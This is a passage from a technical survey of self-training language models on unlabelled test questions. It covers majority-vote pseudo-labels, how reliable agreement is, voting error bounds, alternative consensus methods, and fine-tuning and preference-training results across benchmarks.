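# Self-training language models on unlabelled test questions: agreement thresholds, the bias toward easy questions, and transductive versus online adaptation

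## Training on unlabelled test questions: the idea and its origins

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Self-training on unlabelled test questions is a way to improve a model on a particular set of questions without using their correct answers. The model generates many solutions to each question, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Training then changes the weights so that the model reaches that answer more often.

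*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a word problem. A family orders one 10-dollar appetizer and four 20-dollar entrees and tips 20% of the total, and the model has to work out how much they spend. The correct answer is 108 dollars, 90 for the food and 18 for the tip. Three solutions from the model gave 108, 96 and 108, and the one that gave 96 left out the appetizer.

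Suppose a model answers this question 16 times (the counts are invented) and gets 108 ten times, 96 three times, 90 twice (no tip) and 106 once (a tip on the entrees only). The majority answer is the one that more solutions reach than any other, here 108, and its agreement, or vote share, is 10/16 = 0.625. A majority answer doesn't need more than half the votes. With 5 votes out of 16, 108 would still be the majority answer as long as no other answer had more than 4. If training treats 108 as correct, although nobody has told the model that it is, 108 becomes a pseudo-label, which is an answer the model itself produced, used in place of a human label.

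### Sampling and voting

The 16 answers differ because the program picks each fragment of text at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next fragment. A setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. One complete attempt at a question is a sampled solution, which papers often call a "rollout". Greedy decoding instead always picks the most probable fragment, so it produces only one solution to each question.

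To count votes, a second program has to find the final answer in each solution. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted their models to end with the words "The answer is" and, for arithmetic, took the first number after them. With extracted answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ from $N$ solutions, the majority answer is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

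where the bracket counts 1 when a solution's answer equals $a$ and 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues proposed this as a decoding method, which leaves the model's weights fixed, and named it self-consistency. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. Greedy decoding follows a single route, so if that route is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer every time, even when the correct answer has more total probability across all the routes to it. One of their examples asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40 miles, while sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25.

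On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, majority voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the solution, adjusted for length. That scored 74.1%, no better than plain counting, because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. Majority answers were more accurate on questions where more of the samples agreed, and the later steps of the procedure that filter on agreement rely on that correlation.

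Voting compares only final answers, so it can miss errors elsewhere in a solution. For example, PaLM was asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. One sampled solution correctly answered "no" but gave inexact populations for both cities. Training on that solution would also train the model on those figures. Voting also requires answers that a program can match exactly, which limits it to tasks such as arithmetic and multiple choice, according to *Semantic Voting* (2025).

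Two accuracy figures recur in this literature, and it's easy to confuse them. Single-sample accuracy (pass@1) is the chance that one sampled solution is correct, averaged over questions. Vote accuracy (maj@N) is the fraction of questions on which the majority answer of $N$ solutions is correct. Take three questions with 16 solutions each:

- Question A is the restaurant bill, with 10 correct solutions.
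- Question B has 5 correct solutions, and the other 11 scatter over wrong answers that get at most 3 votes each.
- Question C has 2 correct solutions, and 9 that agree on the same wrong answer.

Single-sample accuracy is (10 + 5 + 2)/48, or 35%. Vote accuracy is 2 out of 3, or 67%. Voting turned B from a 31% chance into a success and C from a 13% chance into a failure, so voting raises accuracy on a set of questions when the gains on questions like B exceed the losses on questions like C.

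### Moving the vote into the weights

Voting over 16 solutions takes 16 times as much computation as generating one, for every question the model answers. Training on the vote does this extra computation up front. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish test-time scaling, which uses more computation on a question and typically leaves the model unchanged, from test-time learning, which changes the model's state. In these terms, voting is test-time scaling, and training on the vote is test-time learning that uses the result of scaling as its training signal.

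There are two common ways to do the training. Fine-tuning on text takes a finished text and adjusts the weights so that the model assigns it a higher probability. For the restaurant question, the ten solutions ending in 108 become training texts and the other six go in the bin. Reinforcement learning has the model sample its own solutions, gives each one a number (its reward) according to some rule, and changes the weights in proportion. In its simplest form the update is

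$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_i$ for the $i$-th sampled solution to question $x$, $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives it, $r_i$ for its reward, $\bar r$ for the average reward of the $N$ solutions, and $\eta$ for a small step size. The update makes solutions with above-average reward more probable and those with below-average reward less probable. Replacing $r_i-\bar r$ with 1 for the majority solutions and 0 for the rest gives fine-tuning again, up to a constant. Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of some solutions, and it usually also samples fresh solutions from the updated model at each step. Papers call reinforcement learning with this resampling "online", whether or not the questions arrive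 one at a time.

### From word senses to test questions

Labelling data is expensive and slow, which motivated most of the work described here. Research on learning from unlabelled data dates back to the 1960s, according to *DoubleMatch* (2022), a paper on image classification. The best-known early example in language processing is Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995). One of its tasks was to decide whether "plant" in a given sentence meant a living thing or a factory. Yarowsky had 7,538 unlabelled occurrences of the word, and used two clue words, "life" and "manufacturing", to label 188 of them, about 2.5%. He trained a classifier on those and ran it on the rest. He then added the occurrences it labelled with a probability above a threshold, retrained, and repeated until the set of unlabelled occurrences stopped changing. Across twelve ambiguous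 words, the method reached 95.5% accuracy when a person spent a couple of minutes per word choosing clues. The same kind of classifier reached 96.1% when trained on hand-labelled data.

Yarowsky kept an occurrence in the training set only while its probability stayed above the threshold, so most early mistakes dropped out as better clues accumulated. Some misleading clues still became entrenched, and he tried to dislodge them by widening the context the classifier used and randomly varying the threshold. Self-training spread to parsing and machine translation, though *Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training* (2009) acknowledges that it had little theory behind it.

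A model that labels its own training data has no outside check on its errors. Co-training adds one by using two models that rely on different evidence. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) tested this on the task of identifying course home pages among 1,051 pages from university computer science departments. One classifier used the words on the page, and the other used the words in links pointing to it. Training began with 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, both classifiers labelled the pages they were most confident about and added them to a shared training set. The combined classifier's error rate fell from 11.1% to 5.0%.

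Blum and Mitchell also proved that if the two kinds of evidence are independent given the true label, and the concept is learnable from randomly mislabelled examples, then a weak starting classifier and unlabelled data are enough to reach any desired accuracy. Independence makes one classifier's mistakes look like random noise to the other, and a learner can average out random noise. Blum and Mitchell doubted that real data would satisfy this condition. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) traces majority-vote training back to co-training, with agreement among samples from one model replacing agreement between views. I think the theorem no longer applies after that replacement, because sixteen samples from the same weights all come from one view, and a misconception in the weights will show up in many of them at once, as in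 question C.

Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013) applied a simple form of self-training to neural networks, taking the class with the highest predicted probability and training on it as if it were the true label. Lee showed that this is in effect a form of entropy regularization, which pushes the network towards confident predictions. The worry that self-training mostly makes a model more confident therefore predates its use on language models. *FixMatch* (2020) combined pseudo-labels with a requirement that predictions stay the same when the input is slightly altered. It also trained only on predictions above a fixed confidence cutoff, a rule that came from a slightly earlier method, UDA, and resembles Yarowsky's threshold.

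None of this applies directly to a language model solving word problems. An image classifier gives a probability for each class on a fixed list, whereas a language model gives probabilities for fragments of text, so the probability of an answer such as "108" is spread over every solution that ends there. The share of sampled solutions that reach an answer estimates its total probability, so agreement among samples can be used in place of a classifier's confidence.

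Wang and colleagues had suggested fine-tuning on the votes as future work, and Huang and colleagues did it later the same year. They sampled 32 solutions per question with PaLM, a 2022 model, and fine-tuned it on every solution that reached the majority answer. On GSM8K test questions, accuracy with a single answer rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost matching the 74.4% that the original model reached by majority vote. The fine-tuned model reached 82.1% by majority vote. Training on the answers without the reasoning reached only 61.6%. Huang and colleagues trained on questions from the training sets and scored the model on separate test questions, so the evaluation was inductive.

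They also found that the best sampling temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2 after training, which they attributed to the model's output becoming less varied. That is a sign of sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on answers the model already gives often, without making new questions solvable. The higher vote accuracy suggests that sharpening wasn't the only effect.

*TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025), applied reinforcement learning directly to unlabelled test questions, rewarding each solution that matched the majority answer. Many variants have followed.

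### What has to be true for this to work

The method assumes that majority answers are correct more often than single samples, and that training can transfer that advantage to the model's weights. Gkountouras and colleagues tested both assumptions on a current small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Their method trains the model to imitate a frozen copy of itself that has one of the majority solutions in its prompt. They trained on the unlabelled questions of each benchmark and scored the model on those same questions, with 32 samples per question. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

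| Benchmark (questions) | One sample, before | Vote of 32, before | One sample, after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023, competition maths (83) | 66.0 | 83.1 | 76.5 | 61% |
| AIME 2024, harder competition maths (30) | 32.5 | 56.7 | 44.6 | 50% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 30.1 | 43.3 | 35.8 | 43% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science (198) | 43.9 | 62.1 | 54.6 | 59% |
| MATH500, mixed-difficulty maths (500) | 89.3 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 30% |

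The first assumption holds on all five benchmarks, though the gap is small on MATH500, where the model already gets most samples right. The rows for the two AIME sets are rough because a single question moves vote accuracy by 3.3 points. The second assumption holds partly. Training recovered roughly 30% of the advantage on MATH500, roughly 60% on AMC, and amounts in between on the other three benchmarks.

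The gain in single-sample accuracy also depends heavily on the training method. When Gkountouras and colleagues ran Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning recipe on the same 83 AMC questions, single-sample accuracy rose only from 66.0 to 66.5. Huang and colleagues had far more questions to train on, which may explain some of the difference. A large gap between vote accuracy and single-sample accuracy shows only that there is room for improvement.

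The procedure involves three choices. One is the agreement threshold, the lowest agreement at which a majority answer counts as a pseudo-label. A threshold of 0.5 accepts question A (0.625) and question C (0.56), whose majority answer is wrong, but rejects question B (0.31), whose majority answer is correct. Coverage, the fraction of questions accepted, is then 2 out of 3, and precision, the fraction of accepted answers that are correct, is 1 out of 2.

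Selecting by agreement skews the mix of training questions toward those the model already finds easy. This difficulty bias can arise even without a threshold. Huang and colleagues kept every solution that reached the majority answer, so a question with 30 votes out of 32 added 30 solutions to the training set, and one with 8 votes added 8.

Self-training on test questions can be transductive or online. In transductive adaptation, the whole unlabelled test set is available in advance, and the model trains on it before being scored on the same questions. In online adaptation, the questions arrive in sequence, and the model must adapt without seeing later ones.

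## Sampling solutions and counting the vote

The first step is to choose how many solutions to sample for each question, and at what temperature. Published sample counts vary widely. *DiSCTT* (Moradi and Mudur, 2026) measures agreement on 8 solutions, then fine-tunes the model on questions where its answers agree and uses reinforcement learning on the rest. *MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) samples 10 and, instead of changing the weights, builds up a memory of reusable instructions from high-agreement questions. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) samples 64 and replaces the vote in test-time reinforcement learning with another way of finding a consensus.

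Training repeats the sampling on every pass through the test set. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Wang and colleagues who proposed self-consistency) sampled 32 solutions per question on each of 40 passes through the 500 questions of MATH500. One training run therefore required 640,000 solutions.

Drawing more samples makes the vote steadier. If a model reaches its most probable answer 60% of the time, the share of $N$ samples that reach it has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/N}$, which is 17 percentage points for 8 samples, 12 for 16 and 6 for 64. With 8 samples, the same question could easily show agreement of 3/8 in one set and 6/8 in the next. Haoyu Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 samples for a small maths model on AMC, and found that more samples gave steadier pseudo-labels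 and steadier gains in accuracy.

Temperature affects the vote too. At temperature $T$, a fragment of text with probability $p$ gets a new probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31. A low temperature therefore raises agreement without adding to the model's knowledge, and agreement figures from different temperatures aren't comparable. Changing the temperature can also change which final answer is the most probable. Haoyu Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and restricted each pick to the smallest set of fragments whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, which excludes the least likely text.

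Tong and Gong ran GPT-4.1-mini, a hosted model, at temperature 0. Ten samples should then be identical, but voting over them raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 48.7% to 59.7%. The samples must have differed, presumably because the hosted model doesn't run exactly the same way each time. On a local model, the same setup could produce ten identical solutions and a meaningless agreement of 100%.

### Turning solutions into votes

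Mehrish and Vascon tell the model to put its final answer in a box, using a formatting command that a program can search for. The Qwen2.5-Math models do this without the instruction, but the other models rarely do, and they score near zero without the instruction. Low accuracy before training may therefore be partly due to formatting, and some of the improvement from training may come from the model learning to use the box.

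Solutions with no answer need their own rule, because a program that treats "empty" as an answer counts them all as votes for the same answer. In one of Mehrish and Vascon's examples, the question asks for $x$ when half of $3x-9$ equals $x+37$. Five of the 64 solutions ended in empty boxes and won the vote, while two reached the correct answer, 83. Discarding empty answers before counting would prevent them from winning, though two votes out of 64 would still show little agreement.

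The program also has to recognise when two answers are the same. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 3/4 and 16 solutions give the following (the counts are invented):

| Answer as written | Votes | Votes after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | (merged into 3/4) |
| 6/8 | 2 | (merged into 3/4) |
| 4/3 | 5 | 5 |
| Two other answers | 1 each | 1 each |

Without merging equivalent answers, the wrong answer wins with an agreement of 5/16, or 31%. With merging, the nine correct solutions are counted together, and the correct answer wins with 9/16, or 56%. Even when the correct answer wins without merging, the measured agreement is lower, and correct solutions written in another form receive no reward.

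Mehrish and Vascon compare answers by symbolic equivalence, meaning that a program checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal, rather than whether their text matches. Removing currency signs, units and thousands separators first lets the program match "$108" with "108 dollars". Numerical tolerance can make the groups of matching answers depend on the order in which the program reads them. For example, if the program treats answers within 0.05 of each other as equal, 0.30 matches 0.34 and 0.34 matches 0.38, but 0.30 doesn't match 0.38.

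If a model is evenly split between two answers, 16 samples tie 20% of the time, 32 samples 14% and 64 samples 10%. An odd number of samples prevents ties when only two answers are possible, but with three answers, 15 samples can still split 6, 6 and 3. Breaking ties with a fixed rule, such as taking whichever tied answer appeared first, makes a run repeatable. Taking the alphabetically first answer is also repeatable, but on multiple-choice questions it would push the model towards option A. Skipping tied questions is the cautious choice, since the samples give no reason to prefer either answer.

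### Two ways for a vote to be wrong

Careful counting still leaves two sources of error, which Haoyu Wang and colleagues separate for a question with only two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that one sampled solution is correct, and $m$ the number of samples. If $\rho$ is below 1/2, the model's most probable answer is wrong, which they call population-majority bias. The other error, finite-rollout variation, occurs when the $m$ samples happen to favour the less probable answer.

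Let $B$ be 1 if the most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V_m$ be the probability that the majority of $m$ samples differs from the most probable answer, and $U_m$ the probability that the majority answer is wrong. Then

$$U_m = (1-B)\,V_m + B\,(1-V_m).$$

When the most probable answer is right, the vote is right whenever it selects that answer, so $U_m = V_m$. When the most probable answer is wrong, the vote is right only if it selects a different answer by chance, so $U_m = 1-V_m$.

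A bound on $V_m$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws. It states that the average of $m$ draws, each 0 or 1, lands at least $t$ above its expected value with probability at most $e^{-2mt^2}$, and the same goes for landing at least $t$ below. For the sample to miss the most probable answer, the fraction of correct solutions has to move from $\rho$ to the other side of 1/2, a distance of $|\rho - 1/2|$. So

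$$V_m \le \exp\!\left(-2m\left|\rho-\tfrac12\right|^2\right).$$

Haoyu Wang and colleagues assume that $m$ is odd, but the bound also holds for even $m$ with any fixed tie-breaking rule. The table compares the bound with the exact probabilities that the vote is right.

| Samples | Vote is right, $\rho = 0.6$ | Vote is right, $\rho = 0.4$ | Upper bound on $V_m$ (both cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 98% |
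| 15 | 79% | 21% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 13% |

The bound is loose, allowing a miss rate of up to 74% with 15 samples when the true rate is 21%. It still correctly shows that $V_m$ shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows, which helps when $\rho$ is 0.6 and hurts when it is 0.4. When the majority answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes it more likely to win.

On a test set of 100 questions, with $\rho = 0.6$ on 70 of them and $\rho = 0.4$ on the other 30, single-sample accuracy is 54%. Expected vote accuracy is 61% with 15 samples and 69% with 101, and it cannot exceed 70% with any number of samples. In general, if $\rho$ is at least $\gamma$ away from 1/2 on every question, the average error of the vote is within $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$ of the share of questions whose most probable answer is wrong. That share cannot be determined from the samples, because an answer with 90% of the votes looks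 the same whether it is right or wrong.

The analysis treats the model as fixed while it produces the samples, so it has to be reapplied after each training update, which may change every $\rho$. The assumption of two possible answers matters more, since most questions have more than two. With three or more, the correct answer can be the most probable one with a probability well under 50%, and the sample size needed depends on the gap between the two most probable answers, not on the distance from 1/2. When the most probable answer is wrong, a vote that avoids it may still pick another wrong answer, so the error on those questions is at least $1-V_m$ instead of equal to it.

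### Open-ended answers and multiple choice

Suppose a model solves a question 30% of the time. If the answer can be any number and the other 70% of solutions are spread over 14 wrong numbers at 5% each, the correct answer wins the vote easily. If the question has four options, the other 70% falls on only three, so at least one of them gets 23% or more. A single tempting distractor outvotes the correct answer if it attracts more than 30% of solutions.

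Samples also agree by chance when a question has few answer options. If a model picks among four letters at random, some letter will get at least 4 votes out of 8 about 45% of the time. With 32 samples, the chance that some letter gets at least half of the votes is below 1%. Eight samples may therefore be enough to detect guessing on open-ended questions, where random guesses rarely coincide, but not on multiple choice. Mehrish and Vascon note that the maths-specialised models in their tests stayed close to the 25% guessing rate on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. Training one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on majority votes lowered its accuracy there from 23.5% to 21.2%.

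Open-ended questions are safer only when wrong answers are scattered. A systematic mistake, such as forgetting a term, leads many solutions to the same wrong number. In a geometry example from Mehrish and Vascon, a line parallel to the base of a triangle creates an angle equal to the sum of two known angles, 35° and 40°. Of 64 solutions, 14 used only one angle and answered 35°, while 8 gave the correct 75°. Scattering also stops helping when correct solutions are very rare. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes hard questions on which the sampled answers vary so much that a wrong one can win with a few votes, especially when the sample is small. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with benchmark difficulty.

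### How well agreement predicts correctness

Tong and Gong measured this for GPT-4.1-mini with 10 samples per question. They accepted a majority answer when agreement exceeded a cutoff set slightly below the model's accuracy on a small validation set. The last column, calculated from their other figures, is approximate because the accuracy on all questions is an average over several runs.

| Benchmark | Vote accuracy, all questions | Questions accepted | Vote accuracy, accepted | Vote accuracy, rejected |
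|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.2% | 442 of 500 | 96.8% | 31% |
| AIME 2024 | 59.7% | 18 of 30 | 94.4% | 8% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.7% | 17 of 30 | 76.5% | 24% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 72.0% | 159 of 198 | 79.9% | 40% |
| MMLU-Pro physics | 83.0% | 181 of 200 | 88.4% | 32% |
| MMLU-Pro engineering | 72.3% | 165 of 200 | 83.0% | 22% |

Agreement separates right answers from wrong ones on all six benchmarks, with accuracy at least 40 points higher on accepted questions than on rejected ones. But the probability that an accepted answer is correct varies by benchmark. Accepted answers were wrong about 3% of the time on MATH-500 and 20% of the time on GPQA-Diamond (32 of 159). The two AIME sets have the same format and similar difficulty, yet accepted answers were 94% correct on one (17 of 18) and 76% correct on the other (13 of 17). The difference is only three wrong answers, so it could be noise.

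Wrong pseudo-labels did little harm in this setup. On AIME 2025, Tong and Gong's method reached 60.3% accuracy when it trained on all the accepted questions, and 60.0% when they used the true answers to remove those with wrong pseudo-labels. The method trains small add-on classifiers and leaves the language model frozen, so the result may not hold for training that changes the model's own weights.

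Moradi and Mudur report how often the majority answer was correct for a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Benchmark | Majority answer correct | One sample, before training | One sample, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, multi-step factual questions | 80.1% | 25.4% | 67.1% |
| AMC | 80.0% | 19.8% | 48.8% |
| MATH-500 | 76.2% | 47.0% | 67.0% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 70.6% | 54.2% | 68.4% |
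| GPQA | 68.3% | 23.2% | 29.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 6.6% | 26.6% |

The ordering fits the pattern that majorities are wrong more often on hard benchmarks, but the figures seem too high to include all questions. If the first column covered every question, a model that answers GPQA questions correctly 23% of the time, roughly the guessing rate, would reach 68% by voting. The figures probably cover only questions with high agreement. In that case they measure precision, and the vote accuracy over the full benchmarks is lower.

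### Alternatives to plain counting

Since a correct answer sometimes loses the vote, several groups have tried to use more information than the count. The obvious candidate is the model's own confidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, present a method called SCOPE, which weights each solution's vote by a confidence score. At each fragment of text, the program takes the $k$ most probable candidates and computes

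$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(j).$$

This number is high when one candidate takes nearly all the probability. With $k=2$, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.20, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. SCOPE averages the scores within each reasoning step and then across the steps, so that a long run of easy text in one step can't outweigh the other steps. In an example from Weiqin Wang and colleagues, eight solutions split 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 over five answers, and the correct answer has two votes. It wins the weighted vote if its solutions are on average more than 1.5 times as confident as the three for the most common answer.

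SCOPE also divides the samples into subgroups and gives each its own pseudo-label, by drawing solutions at random from the whole pool and taking a weighted vote. On a lopsided question, every subgroup gets the same label. On a close one, different subgroups may get different labels, so more than one answer can earn a reward. The ablation separates the two ideas (accuracy in percent after training):

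| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Same model, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | Same model, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 16.5 | 9.9 | 47.1 | 27.4 |
| Confidence weighting only | 16.7 | 11.1 | 47.9 | 26.9 |
| Subgroups only | 20.4 | 11.8 | 47.7 | 28.4 |
| Both | 22.5 | 14.9 | 52.7 | 31.0 |

Confidence weighting alone changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.2 points, a small change on 30-question tests. This agrees with the original self-consistency experiments, where weighting votes by probability did no better than plain counting. The combination did better, but still only 30.7% of the smaller model's pseudo-labels were correct, up from 25.4% with plain voting.

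Mehrish and Vascon add a third kind of evidence, the similarity between solutions. Their method, CoRE, builds a graph that links two sampled solutions if their answers are equivalent. The link is stronger when their reasoning uses similar wording and when the model assigned both a high probability. Every solution starts with equal weight. CoRE then repeatedly multiplies each solution's weight by the strength of its links to the others, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The weight ends up on one group of strongly linked solutions, and their answer becomes the pseudo-label.

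If all links are equally strong, the largest group wins and the method reduces to majority voting. A smaller correct group of $n$ solutions, with link strength $c$, can beat a wrong group of $m$ solutions, with link strength $c_w$, only if

$$c > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\,c_w.$$

For eight correct solutions to match 24 wrong ones in the vote, the links among the correct solutions must be 23/7, or about 3.3, times as strong as those among the wrong ones. Similarity in wording rarely differs that much between the two groups. Taking the model's confidence into account lowers the required ratio to just under 1 at the confidence gap that Mehrish and Vascon measured between correct and incorrect groups. The gain disappears when the model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

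The experiments covered seven models on six sets of questions, with three runs for each of the 42 pairs. The table shows the average gain in single-sample accuracy over the untrained model. The middle two rows are averages calculated from the paper's results.

| How the pseudo-label is chosen | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | +20.4 |
| Graph without confidence | +19.5 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | +20.5 |
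| CoRE (graph and confidence) | +21.7 |

CoRE scores 1.3 points higher than plain voting. It did better on 27 of the 42 pairs, worse on 13 and the same on 2. Its advantage was most consistent on the two hardest levels of MATH-500, where it beat the vote in 13 of 14 cases, but plain voting did better on the full MATH-500 for six of the seven models. The gains over the untrained models look inflated. Llama-3.1-8B scores 48.6% on MATH-500 before training but 5.9% and 4.8% on the two hardest levels, which make up about half of the questions, so it would need around 96% on the rest. Missing boxes could explain such low scores. The comparison between CoRE and the vote doesn't have this problem, because both start from the same baseline.

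On 128 level-4 questions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CoRE correctly answered 10 questions that the majority vote got wrong, but missed 4 that the vote got right. In most of the 10, the group that won the vote consisted of empty or endlessly repetitive solutions, so better handling of invalid answers would have achieved part of this gain.

Another approach ignores the vote counts and has the model choose the answer. Wu, Tan and colleagues call their method self-reflective test-time reinforcement learning. Their paper, *Beyond Majority Voting*, has the same main title as the SCOPE paper but is separate work. The program groups solutions by final answer, picks one representative from each group and shortens it to its core steps. The model then compares the shortened solutions and selects the most plausible, so an answer with 2 votes has no disadvantage against one with 20. Because this discards the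 information in the counts, it should help only when the model is better at judging solutions than at producing them.

Three of these studies trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, on AIME 2024, which allows a rough comparison:

| Study | Untrained | Trained on plain vote | Trained on the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiqin Wang and colleagues (SCOPE) | 26.5% | 47.1% | 52.7% |
| Mehrish and Vascon (CoRE) | 24.3% | 46.7% | 42.8% |
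| Wu and colleagues (self-reflection) | 29.1% | 46.7% | 55.8% |

The plain-vote results are nearly identical, which makes this comparison more credible than most across papers. Self-reflection has the largest gain, 9.1 points, but with only 30 questions that is fewer than three more solved. Haoyu Wang and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation, scoring each solution by how much the latest training update raised its probability and choosing the answer with the highest total. Compared with counting votes, this added 1.2 points on AMC and 1.9 on MATH500 for a 3-billion-parameter model. The score could also favour a mistake that the update has just reinforced.

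### Questions with several valid answers

Everything so far assumes one correct answer per question, but some questions have several. For example, a question may ask for a causal structure that fits the data when more than one does. Suppose 16 samples contain one valid answer 10 times, another valid answer twice, and four different errors once each. A vote rewards the first answer and gives zero to the second and to the errors. After enough training, the model gives only the first. Rewarding rare answers instead would protect the second, but the errors are rarer still and would get a larger reward.

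Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-TTRL*, resolve this by using counts only to measure rarity. To estimate correctness, they have the same model check each distinct answer several times, reasoning backwards from the answer to see whether it satisfies the conditions of the question. Answers that pass often enough enter a "correct" set, those that mostly fail get no reward, and those in between get a partial reward and another check the next time the question comes up. An answer in the correct set that appears $n$ times in $G$ samples earns

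$$\lambda + (1-\lambda)\frac{G}{n},$$

where $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls how much rarity counts. With $\lambda = 0.5$ (a value chosen for illustration), the common valid answer in the example earns 1.3 per solution and the rare one 4.5.

The MS-TTRL experiments measure recovery rate, the share of all valid answers that the model finds in a fixed number of attempts. On a task of reconstructing three-dimensional structures, training on the majority vote left both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B at 9.1%, even though nearly every answer they gave was valid. MS-TTRL reached 28.4% with the 1.7B model and 57.1% with the 8B model, about the same as a method trained with the true labels. Across ten combinations of task and model, it beat the better of two label-free alternatives by 19.1 points on average. Training took about 23% longer than with plain voting on the three tasks that were timed.

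The result is weaker on MACE-Math, a set of maths problems with several solutions. MS-TTRL recovered 44.3% of the valid answers and majority voting recovered 34.4%, but the untrained model recovered more than either. Self-checking reduced the damage from training on the vote but did not eliminate it. When a model checks its own answer, it can repeat the misconception that produced it.

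## Training on the majority answer

Counting the votes gives each question a pseudo-label, which researchers use to train the model in four main ways. They fine-tune it on the solutions that reached the majority answer, train it to prefer those solutions over ones that lost the vote, reward it for matching the majority answer, or train it to imitate a copy of itself whose prompt includes a solution that reached that answer. The results differ widely. Much of the difference comes from how the methods use the losing solutions, and from how little most of them gain from questions on which every sample agrees.

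### Fine-tuning on agreeing solutions

Training works by lowering a number, the loss. For a question with $N$ sampled solutions, the fine-tuning loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,a_i=\hat a}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where the sum includes only solutions whose answer $a_i$ equals the majority answer $\hat a$. Lowering the loss makes those solutions more probable.

The effect depends on how many solutions the program throws away. If all 16 samples agree, it throws away none, and the model trains on a fair sample of its own output. That sample already matches the model's probabilities, so on average the first update changes nothing. More generally, if the model reaches the majority answer with probability $f$ when sampling at temperature 1, the average first update raises $f$ with a strength proportional to $f(1-f)$. This is 0.25 at 50% agreement, 0.06 at 15/16 and zero at unanimity.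 Unanimous questions therefore have the least effect, even though they supply the most training text.

### Training on pairs of solutions

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, also use the solutions that lost the vote. Their method, ScPO, samples 8 solutions per question and pairs a solution $y^+$ that has the most common answer with a solution $y^-$ that has the least common one. Each pair gets a weight $w$, the difference in votes divided by the number of samples. On the restaurant question, where 108 got ten votes out of 16 and 106 got one, the weight would be 9/16, or 0.56. The loss is

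$$L = -w\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)-\frac{\alpha w}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this round of training, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $|y^+|$ is the length of the preferred solution, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants (1 and 0.5 in the experiments). The first term comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method. It shrinks as the model comes to favour $y^+$ over $y^-$ more strongly than $\pi_0$ does. The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on $y^+$.

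Prasad and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3 8B base model on several thousand unlabelled GSM8K questions and tested it on separate questions. The table shows accuracy after two rounds of training.

| Training | One greedy solution | Vote of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 51.8% |
| Fine-tuning on majority solutions | 56.7% | 62.6% |
| ScPO | 63.9% | 71.1% |
| Preference pairs built from true answers | 64.3% | 72.6% |

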